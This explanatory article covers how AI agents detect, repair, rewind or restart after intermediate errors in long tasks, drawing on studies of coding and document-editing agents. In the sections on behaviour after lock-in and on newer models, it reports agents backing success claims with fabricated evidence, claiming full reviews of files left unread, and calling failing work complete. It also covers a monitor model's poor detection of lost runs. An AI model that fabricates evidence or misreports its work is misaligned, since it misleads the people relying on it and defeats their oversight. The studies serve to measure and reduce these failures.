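# How AI agents detect and recover from their own errors in long tasks, and when restarting beats repair

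## What an intermediate error is and how an agent can respond

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next action until it treats the task as done. People give agents work that takes dozens or hundreds of steps, such as fixing a bug in a large code base or turning a year of accounts into a report, and some of those steps will go wrong. A wrong step in the middle need not spoil the outcome, since the agent may correct it later, but if it goes uncorrected, all the later steps build on it. The agent, or the person running it, can then repair the work as it stands, go back to an earlier saved state, or start over. The best choice depends largely on where the damage is.

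### The loop, the context and the artefacts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. A step is one pass through the cycle, and a run is one attempt at the task from first step to last.

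The harness is the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a fuller definition, in which the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where to store state, when to run checks, how to recover from failures and when to stop. Recovery therefore depends partly on the harness, because even a very capable model can't return to a state that the harness didn't save.

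Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the tokens (word fragments) included when a model generates its output. These include the agent's own earlier steps, which matters for error recovery. Bolin points out that in Codex each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so a mistaken command from step 3, along with whatever the model wrote about it, is normally still in the context at step 30.

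Models can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Some agents also write notes to a file and read them later. A mistake can remain in the shorter version or the notes after the text where it first appeared is gone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that changes "not checked" to "verified".

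Artefacts are the files, documents, databases and other products that the agent creates or changes. Bolin notes that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the user's machine, and the closing message is a report on that code. Artefacts stay on disk whatever happens to the conversation.

### Errors, failures and decisive errors

In an invented example, a shop asks an agent to convert its yearly ledger, a text file of 1,200 rows, into a spreadsheet and add monthly totals, charts and a one-page summary. The ledger holds 1,160 sales worth $480,000 and 40 refunds worth $30,000, so the true net revenue is $450,000. The agent opens the ledger at step 1 and matches the old columns to the new ones at step 2. At step 3 it writes and runs a conversion script that keeps only rows with a positive amount, which drops the refunds because the ledger records them as negative amounts. The script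 finishes normally and prints a count of 1,160 rows. In steps 4 to 9 the agent computes totals, draws charts and writes a summary, each of which is sound given its input, but the summary reports net revenue of $480,000.

An error is a wrong action, belief or state partway through a run, whether or not the agent later corrects it. A failure is a final result that does not meet the task's requirements. Dropping the refunds is an error, and it leads to a failure if the agent gives the shop a report with the wrong revenue. If the agent finds the missing rows at step 10 and fully corrects the mistake, the run contains an error but no failure.

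Researchers define "error" slightly differently. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) use the word for a problematic step, while in *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) use it for an incorrect system state that may lead to failure. Wang and colleagues, borrowing terms from dependable computing, call the cause a fault and the resulting deviation in state an error. In their terms, the faulty filter in the script is the fault and the incomplete spreadsheet is the error. The distinction matters in practice because correcting the script does not fix a spreadsheet it has already written.

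Many runs contain several errors, and only some of them affect the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error in a failed run as decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action in its place, keeping every earlier step the same and letting later steps adjust.

More than one step can pass this test. In the ledger run, step 3 passes, and step 9 might too, if comparing against the original ledger before writing the summary would have exposed the gap soon enough. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest such step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) does the same, to separate the origin of a failure from its later spread. The earliest decisive error need not be the agent's first error, since the agent might have mislabelled a column at step 2 and fixed it at once. The label can be applied only in hindsight, because an agent at step 5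 has no failed result to reason back from.

### Two places where damage sits

By the end of step 9, the dropped refunds have damaged both the artefacts and the agent's context. The spreadsheet lacks 40 rows, so the totals, charts and summary omit them too. The context contains the faulty script, the reassuring row count, the $480,000 figure and perhaps the agent's own remark that the conversion is complete. If the agent repairs only the files, this misleading material stays in its context, and clearing the conversation does not repair the files.

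*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into its recovery system. It represents a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run at one moment, as a pair (c, s), where c is the context and s is the state of the environment, here the files in the agent's working folder. A harness that stores the two separately can also restore them separately. Commercial tools already do this. For example, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a menu from which the user can restore the code, the conversation, or both. Since the context and the environment can each be kept or reset, there are four combinations.

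| | Keep the context | Reset the context |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the artefacts | Patching | New conversation, same files |
| Reset the artefacts | Old context, clean files | Rewinding (both return to a checkpoint partway through) or restarting (both return to the original input) |

An agent patches errors by default. In the ledger case, it would add the 40 refund rows, recompute the totals, redraw the charts and correct the summary. Patching keeps all the existing work, including the good work of steps 1 and 2, and takes little effort if the agent knows exactly what depends on the missing rows. The danger is that the agent will miss something, such as a chart caption where it typed "$480,000" as plain text, which won't update automatically.

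Patching also works only if the lost information still exists somewhere. Here it does, because the script wrote to a new file and left the ledger unchanged. By contrast, Zhuang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent overwrote six test files that were malformed on purpose. It later made new malformed files, but their contents did not match the originals.

Opening a new conversation on the same files removes the agent's earlier claims and its attachment to the script, but also the record of how the spreadsheet was made. A fresh agent that sees a tidy table of 1,160 rows has little reason to suspect that there were ever 1,200, unless it is instructed to check the ledger. This response suits cases where the conversation is confused but the files are correct, which is the reverse of the ledger case.

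The opposite combination deletes the spreadsheet and everything derived from it but keeps the conversation. Anthropic's *file checkpointing*, the documentation of the same feature for programmers, describes returning files to an earlier state while leaving the conversation history intact. An agent that has already worked out what went wrong keeps its diagnosis, but its context now describes files that no longer exist and still includes the faulty script, which the agent could reuse.

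Rewinding to a checkpoint taken after step 2 keeps the column mapping and discards steps 3 to 9 from both places. This is close to ideal here, provided someone has identified step 3 as the source of the error. A checkpoint taken after step 3 would restore a spreadsheet without refunds. An agent returned to the same position with no record of the first attempt may also well write the same script again. Zhuang and colleagues address this by adding to the restored context a short summary of what the agent learned from the abandoned attempt.

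A rewind also undoes only the changes the harness recorded. Claude Code's checkpoints track edits made with its own editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, so a rewind could leave a spreadsheet written by a script, like the one in the example, unchanged.

When the agent restarts, it goes back to the original ledger and the original request. It loses the column mapping too, and it must repeat all nine steps and could make new errors at each one. But nobody has to know which step was at fault or which files depend on it. A restart cannot remove a cause that was already in the original ledger or request. If the shop's instructions were unclear about whether refunds count, the second run may drop them as the first did.

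### The chance of an error-free run

A simple formula shows why long tasks make errors hard to avoid. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and T the number of steps. If errors strike independently, the chances of getting each step right multiply:

P(no error in T steps) = (1 − ε)^T

With ε = 0.02 and T = 50, this gives 0.98^50, so an agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete about 36% of its fifty-step runs without an error. At 99% per step, Wang and colleagues calculate, the chance drops below one half at step 69. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the probability is never greater than e^(−εT), because log(1 − ε) is never greater than −ε. In the example, this bound is e^(−1), or about 37%, which is close to the exact value. For small ε, the probability depends almost entirely on the product εT, so halving the error rate allows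 a run about twice as long with the same chance of no errors.

The 36% figure is the agent's chance of success only under a further assumption, stated in the same derivation, that the final answer is correct if and only if every step is correct. This assumption does not hold for agents that can correct themselves, and Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful coding runs in their sample had recovered from at least one error. If the agent in the example eventually recovers in half of the runs where it errs, its success rate is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, or 68%, with the same error rate per step.

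Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails for good with probability b. They set q = 0.03 and b = 0.05. If r is zero, the chance that the run is clean after 100 steps is 0.97^100, or about 5%, the same as under the simple formula. If r is 0.25, the chance rises to about 60%. These values are illustrative, not measured on real agents, but they show how much difference recovery can make, which the simple formula ignores.

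The independence assumption is also doubtful. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which examined how models keep track of a changing state through long chains of reasoning, found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The higher rate does not lower the 36% figure, because no step in an error-free run follows an error, so the product includes only the error rate when every earlier step was correct. It matters after a first error, when it makes further errors more likely.

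### What recovery requires

Duan and colleagues use "self-recovery" to mean that the agent resolves an error by its own further reasoning and actions, without outside help. In one of their examples, an agent searching for flights selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" there at step 4. It recognises the mistake at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the airline's page to resume the search. The error, its recognition and its repair happen at different steps, and an agent can stall between any two of them. Recognition is also not always visible. In another of their examples, an agent flips back and forth between two product pages and then picks the right product, without any sign that it had diagnosed the loop.

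Recovering from an error buried as deep as the missing refunds has four stages: noticing that something is wrong, locating the cause, choosing a response and checking the result. Suppose that at step 10 the agent compares its total with the shop's bank statement and notices that it is $30,000 too high. If the agent then attributes the gap to bank fees and enters a $30,000 adjustment, the grand total will match the bank statement, but the monthly charts will still be wrong and 40 rows will still be missing. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern repairing the wrong problem. Wang and colleagues describe a related pattern, in which an agent detects that it is going in circles and makes a new plan, but the new plan is based on the same belief that caused the loop, so the loop returns in another form.

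An agent's options depend on how well it has located the error. Patching requires knowing the error and everything that depends on it. Rewinding requires only a checkpoint safely before the error, and restarting doesn't require locating the error at all. An agent that can tell its result is wrong but not why therefore has some reason to prefer a restart, even if that means repeating good work.

However the agent responds, it has to check the result at the end against something the error did not affect. Adding up the converted spreadsheet again will give the same $480,000. Comparing row counts exposes the error, because the original ledger has 1,200 rows and the spreadsheet has 1,160.

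## When errors begin and when they become visible

In the ledger example, the agent dropped the refunds at step 3, but nothing looked wrong until it compared its total with a bank statement at step 10. Zhao and colleagues looked for delays like this in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. In half of those runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign appeared at a median of around step 16. By then, more than half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered.

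### The runs and their annotation

The runs come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 240 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a terminal, such as setting up a shared folder for a research group. Automated tests check only the machine's final state. Zhao and colleagues paired seven models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B) with three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus 2). They kept the 89 tasks that all 21 combinations had covered and dropped incomplete runs. That left 1,794 runs, 610 successful and 1,184 failed, with more than 63,000 steps in total. About 71% of the runs came from an existing public collection. Excluding runs that timed out or crashed may bias the sample, for instance by removing the slowest failures.

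Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an annotation of each run, with supporting evidence. Two people then independently read every failed run in full, checked the evidence and set the final labels, settling disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.83 for the causes of errors and at least 0.94 for their timing. Some of that agreement may come from the draft, since both annotators worked from it.

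### Three moments in a failed run

For each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which they saw no correct recovery (lock-in), and the first visible sign of the error, if there was one. The medians were step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the typical decisive error came about a quarter of the way through.

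The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, although the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12. These figures are compatible because the median of a set of gaps need not equal the gap between the medians. For example, if three runs go wrong at steps 3, 7 and 15 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 16 respectively, the medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are nine, one and one, with a median of one.

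The number of steps left for repair after the decisive error varied widely. No steps were left in 39% of the failed runs, and three or more were left in 44%. The latter group includes 239 runs, about a fifth of the failed runs, with more than ten steps left. A safeguard that needs a few steps to react could therefore help in a large minority of cases.

Lock-in means only that this agent never recovered in this run. A second attempt from the same step might have succeeded.

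Fatal errors would tend to come early even if the opening steps were no riskier than the rest. If an agent had the same 9% chance of a fatal error at every step, the median fatal error in a 27-step run would also fall at step 7, because fewer runs reach the later steps without having already failed. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten newer coding agents chains of 20 requests on the same code base. The failure rate per request, 3% to 6%, did not fall as the chains went on. A request is a coarser unit than a step, but this suggests that a good start doesn't make an agent safe later.

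### A folder change that failed silently

One annotated run shows how an error can stay hidden. GPT-5, running in Terminus 2, had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it with `cd`, which changes the current folder. The command printed nothing and left the agent in `/app`. Because `cd` also normally prints nothing when it works, the agent assumed the command had succeeded.

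The search probably found no repository, so the command would have received a dot, the shell's name for the current folder. Moving to the current folder produces no error.

At step 6 the agent tried to set up a Git branch, again saw no output, and settled on building the site in `/app`. The annotators placed lock-in at this step. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote pages without getting an error. At step 23 it tried to add them to the repository, and Git returned "not a git repository". This was 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 after lock-in.

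The steps in between ran without errors because a web page can be written in any folder. The agent could have exposed the mistake at step 3 with one short command that prints the name of the current folder. Even at step 23, it could presumably have found or created the repository and moved the pages there, so "lock-in" here describes the agent's behavior more than a limit on its options.

### Why false premises are hard to see

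The annotators also recorded what triggered each decisive error. Zhao and colleagues group the triggers by whether the agent misused available information, lacked the necessary knowledge or skill, or met an obstacle outside its control.

| Group | Trigger | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misused information (57.9%) | False premise: acting on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| | Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
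| | Misreading output | 4.4% |
| | Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| | Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Lack of competence (32.8%) | Missing knowledge of the domain or tools | 24.0% |
| | Sound strategy, faulty execution | 8.8% |
| Environment (9.4%) | External obstacle | 8.8% |
| | Other | 0.6% |

Misused information was the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

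In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared` because it acted on a false premise. It first tried to create the folder with `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant only that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command was to create the folder without `sudo` and, only if that worked, use `sudo` to create a user group. The same message came back, which implies that the folder now existed, but the agent took it as a second refusal. It built the shared folder under `/root` instead, set the group and access rules there, and ran a check that confirmed the rules were in place.

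An agent chooses each action to fit its context. Once the context includes the mistaken belief "I lack permission", using another folder is a sensible next step, and so is setting the access rules there. The final check tests the workaround but not the belief. Someone who reads the run looking for contradictions between steps will find few, because the main conflict is between the belief and the actual state of the machine. That conflict becomes visible only when an action depends on the belief being true and returns a result, as the Git command did at step 23 of the website run.

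Newer models may fail for a different mix of reasons. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,028 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks from 45 benchmarks. The most common problems were wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and failures on hidden tests, which the researchers attribute to gaps in comprehension, knowledge and reasoning.

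The two studies are hard to compare, though. Shi and colleagues classified failures by their form and Zhao and colleagues by their trigger, so the same failure can be a faulty algorithm in one study and a false premise in the other. A selection of hard tasks should also contain more cases of real inability. Gemini 3.1 Pro did most of the labelling for the newer study, and its labels agreed moderately with the human reference labels (kappa = 0.51).

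### What agents do after lock-in

Few agents stop once a run is beyond recovery. Zhao and colleagues classified each failed run by the behaviour that took up most of its steps after this point (lock-in), and counted all of those steps as wasted.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
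| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem, like the $30,000 adjustment in the ledger example, does the most harm. Trying again with the same mistaken diagnosis is unlikely to help, so the agent would do better to test the diagnosis first.

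Fabrication is more common than it appears in the table, because it often occurs in runs where the main behaviour is something else. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point backed a claim of success with fake evidence. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median start was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause. The timing is consistent with this, but the start of fabrication and the lock-in step aren't fully independent measurements, because faked results give annotators a reason to judge that recovery has ended.

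Newer agents also give misleading reports, though researchers usually measure something broader than fabricated evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve models to review every file in a set. The agents left some files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its final report or did not mention the unread files.

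### How successful runs differed

Zhao and colleagues found that the agent recovered from an error in 71% of successful runs. Recovery took a median of 5 steps in those runs, compared with 12 for recovery attempts in failed runs.

A visible error signal appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Before lock-in, however, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a study of agents on scientific workflows, likewise found that error messages alone do little to predict the outcome. At least one tool error occurred in 94.2% of its Claude Code runs that passed and 80.7% of those that did not.

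The comparison doesn't establish that agents would succeed more often if they paid more attention to error signals, though they might. Easier tasks may produce both clearer messages and more successes. The measure may also favour successful runs. A successful run never locks in, so responses count throughout it. In a failed run only responses before lock-in count, and the median first sign came after the median lock-in.

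Zhao and colleagues suggest capping the effort an agent spends on a repair, since long repairs rarely work. A cap would prevent many wasted steps but also cut off some slow recoveries from difficult errors. The study did not test what an agent gains by stopping at a given point.

### Whether an outside monitor can catch the failure in time

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could detect a lost run while it was still going. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of a run, hid the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 such openings, cut at different points from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

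The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most lost runs. It caught 18.2% of the openings that had passed lock-in when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. The median alarm gave no advance warning, and the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, depending on the setup.

Giving the monitor the task's requirements helped most with errors that look harmless on their own. Detection rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises. It barely changed for environment problems, from 38% to 42%, because a missing network connection or a broken package usually shows up in the output. By contrast, a folder under `/root` with correct access rules is wrong only because the task asked for `/srv/shared`, so a monitor needs that requirement to recognize the error. The agent had the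 full instructions from the start and still went wrong, so having a requirement in the context does not guarantee that a model will apply it.

A monitor might score well just by detecting hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) controls for this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Zhao and colleagues' monitor raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of openings from successful runs, which makes it less likely that it relied on task difficulty alone.

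### Timing in other tasks and newer models

The seven models in the Terminal-Bench study date from 2025, and current ones are far more capable. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which annotated failed Terminal-Bench runs separately, also puts the median first mistake at step 7. But it covers largely the same models and draws on the same public collection, so it is stronger evidence that the annotation is reliable than that the result holds for new agents. Errors don't always start early in coding work. On SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software, Rahman and colleagues found a median first mistake at step 14, in failed runs with a median length of 23 steps.

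They also found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. Zhao and colleagues marked a decisive error in every failed run, so some of those labels may be falsely precise.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured where runs went wrong instead of judging it in hindsight. They took failed SWE-bench runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open-weight model, and repeatedly resumed the agent from different points in each run. The share of resumed runs that succeeded estimates the agent's chance of success at that point. In one run, the estimate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when the agent ran an ordinary file search that led it to the wrong part of the code.

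Across 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through. In 35 of them, it came no later than the agent's first edit, while the agent was still exploring. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the drop. Shen and colleagues defined this point as the step from which the chance of success stayed below 15%, with 95% confidence. This is stronger evidence that a run is beyond recovery than seeing a single run fail to recover.

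In 30 of the 47 runs, however, the chance of success fell over several steps, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. The runs came from only 21 tasks, all of which the agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so they provide little evidence about tasks far beyond its ability.

The evidence for the newest models covers project stages rather than single steps. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, software projects of 5 to 15 stages, each with a budget of two to four hours. In the first fifth of a project, 34.9% of runs had passed every stage so far, and by the last fifth, 9.0% had. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported the work complete without naming any failing check or missing feature.

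Many of these agents had seen the tests pass. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program that lays out web pages. It passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floating elements, the boxes that text flows around. Only 2 of the public tests covered the layout of floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests that decided the result.

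## How errors accumulate in documents and code

An agent's error can remain after its conversation ends, because the next agent starts from the files the first one left. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) put documents through 20 edits, each in a new conversation, to measure the damage carried by the files alone. The best of the 19 models they tested kept about 81% of the content.

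### Twenty edits to one document

The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python code. Each of its 310 test cases has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of editing tasks, and some related files that the model doesn't need.

Every editing task consists of a forward instruction and its inverse. In one task, the forward instruction is to split the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, into separate files by expense category, and the inverse is to merge those files back into one ledger in date order. This round trip should reproduce the original ledger. If the model leaves out an entry during the split, the merge can't restore it.

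A full test has ten round trips, or 20 edits. Tasks repeat only when the case runs out of new ones. Each edit starts from the files the previous edit produced, so an entry lost in the second round trip is normally still missing in the tenth.

Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each of the 52 domains. After each round trip, the parser turns the document into structured data, compares it with the original, and scores how much of the content was preserved. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not. The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as a general-purpose judge, which would have been easier to build, but its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores on the harder comparisons.

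| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits if every round trip cost as much as the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |

After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost an average of about half of the content. Python was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a domain if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models were ready for Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for only 11 of the 52 domains.

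A good score after one round trip did not guarantee a good score after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started almost level, but GPT-5 fell from 91.5 to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 from 91.1 to 64.1.

These scores are for models from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Microsoft Research's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, described the benchmark as a stress test and pointed out that commercial systems can reduce such losses by checking the work between steps.

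The method can also make models look better than they are. A model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to undo, so it may score well on the round trip. GPT-5.4 checked a sample of 12,409 edits and judged that 16.7% carried out only part of the instruction.

### What a new conversation leaves in place

For each edit, the model received the current files and one instruction, with no messages from earlier edits, so damage could pass from one edit to the next only through the files. Clearing the context would not have stopped it, because each edit already started with a clear context. Of the four ways to respond to an error, this corresponds to starting a new conversation on the same files, 19 times in a row.

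A fresh conversation does remove errors in the context, which can cause separate harm. But to notice a missing entry, as with the shop's refunds, the model needs the original or a record of what the ledger should contain, such as the number of entries or the total.

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out each changed file in full, which gave them many chances to alter something by accident. Laban and colleagues so also tested four OpenAI models with a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without.

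The researchers suggest two reasons. Working with tools made the models read two to five times as many tokens, and most of the tasks also required understanding the text, so a short script could not do them. Even when it could run code, GPT-5.4 used a script for only 45% of its changes and made most of the others by writing out the files directly.

But the tools did not make GPT-5.4's losses accumulate faster. With tools, it was already 5 points behind after the first round trip, and the gap then narrowed to 3. The harness was very basic, and the follow-up note warns against treating it as representative of commercial agents. The experiment shows that access to tools alone doesn't protect a document, but a harness that compares the file before and after each edit might.

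### Few errors, but severe ones

The average scores fall smoothly, but a typical document comes through several round trips almost intact and then loses a large part of its content in one. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a loss of at least 10 points in a single round trip. By the end of the test, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents had at least one critical failure, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. These failures accounted for 81% to 86% of the three models' total losses.

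A check after each edit could therefore prevent most of the damage even if it missed some small errors, and a copy saved just before a critical failure would often be nearly complete. Tasks that reorganise the whole document, such as splitting and merging, tended to do more damage than local changes to the text, so they deserve the closest checks.

The check has to cover more than size, though. In the weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, missing content made up 70% to 73% of the loss. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, it made up only 22% to 27%, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Counting rows exposes the missing refunds in the shop's ledger, but not a $300 refund that had become $800.

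Longer documents degrade more. In a separate experiment with five kinds of list-like document, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 after 20 edits on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant files from the main experiment raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

### Why the losses slow down

Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, which overstates the loss if it means that each round trip removes the same fraction of the remaining content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate it would have kept 72% after ten (0.968^10), but it kept 81%. The difference between the predicted and actual figures is larger for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as the last column of the table shows.

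Part of the explanation is that the tasks repeat. The benchmark has 2,125 tasks for 310 cases, or just under seven per case, so by the eighth round trip most documents are repeating a task. If the model dropped the payment references when it first split the ledger, it can't drop them again. Changing one wrong amount to another doesn't lower the score further either.

Gemini's scores fit this account well. After six round trips its score was 83.9, close to the 82.3 expected from a constant rate of loss. The losses then shrank quickly, and the tenth round trip caused no further loss.

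Laban and colleagues also gave models the same task ten times in a row. GPT-5.4 lost 6 points in the first round trip and only 7 more in the next nine, ending at 87.1. It ended at 66.9 when the tasks varied on the same documents.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the losses of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 slowed before most tasks had repeated. Differences between documents probably contribute. Suppose that 80% of documents lose nothing and the other 20% lose 16% of their remaining content in every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8%, the same as Gemini's. After ten, the fragile documents retain 0.84^10, or about 17%, of their content, and the overall average is about 83%. A uniform loss of 3.2% per round trip would leave 0.968^10, or about 72%. The average falls more slowly than that because most documents lose nothing, even though each fragile document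 decays at a constant rate.

The effect of document length follows the same pattern. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 points after ten. The effect became only about five times as large with ten times as many edits, although Laban and colleagues say that it "snowballs".

When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7 and had not levelled off. Earlier damage also sometimes made a later task impossible. In round trips that ended with a score below 20, about 8% of the edits had an instruction that no longer made sense for the damaged document, for instance because the part it referred to was gone.

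### Programs that agents extend themselves

Results for Python were good in DELEGATE-52, but those tasks only required restoring the original program. Software projects usually keep growing, and each new feature depends on how the agent built the earlier ones. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. An agent writes a program for the first stage, then extends its own code to meet a new specification at each later stage. As in DELEGATE-52, the files carry over but the conversation does not.

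In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then patterns that match the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it later. The specification describes only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal design, and it never sees the tests.

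Orlanski and colleagues count a stage as fully solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages. None of the 15 models fully solved all the stages of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, fully solved 29 of the 196 stages. It passed all the tests of new behaviour in 55 stages, so in 26 of these the program failed only on behaviour required by an earlier stage. Either the old feature had never worked properly or the agent had broken it while adding the new one.

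The core tests cover behaviour the specification explicitly describes. Across the models, the share of stages that passed them fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a stage more than doubled. But later stages may be harder, and the study did not test agents on the same late stages starting from clean code.

The study also measured the quality of the code, apart from whether it worked. One measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The other, structural erosion, is the degree to which a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with each added branch:

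mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

For example, a function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × 10, or 200. Ten smaller functions, each with a CC of 4 and 25 lines, have a mass of 20 each, or 200 in total. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 as its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. Much of the growth came from seven command-line options, each with its own nearly identical block of code. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects.

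### Whether bad early design causes later failures

The study's data give little support to the idea that messy code made the later stages fail. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next stage was −0.018, which is practically zero. Erosion predicted the next stage's cost slightly better, with a correlation of 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better than erosion did, with correlations of −0.212 for the pass rate and 0.502 for the cost.

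Orlanski and colleagues found a similar result when they tested different prompts. Telling GPT-5.5 to avoid functions that do too much, heavy nesting and similar faults cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of fully solved stages also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code was not enough to prevent failures over three to eight stages. It could still be useful, since the instruction itself may have distracted the model from getting the program right.

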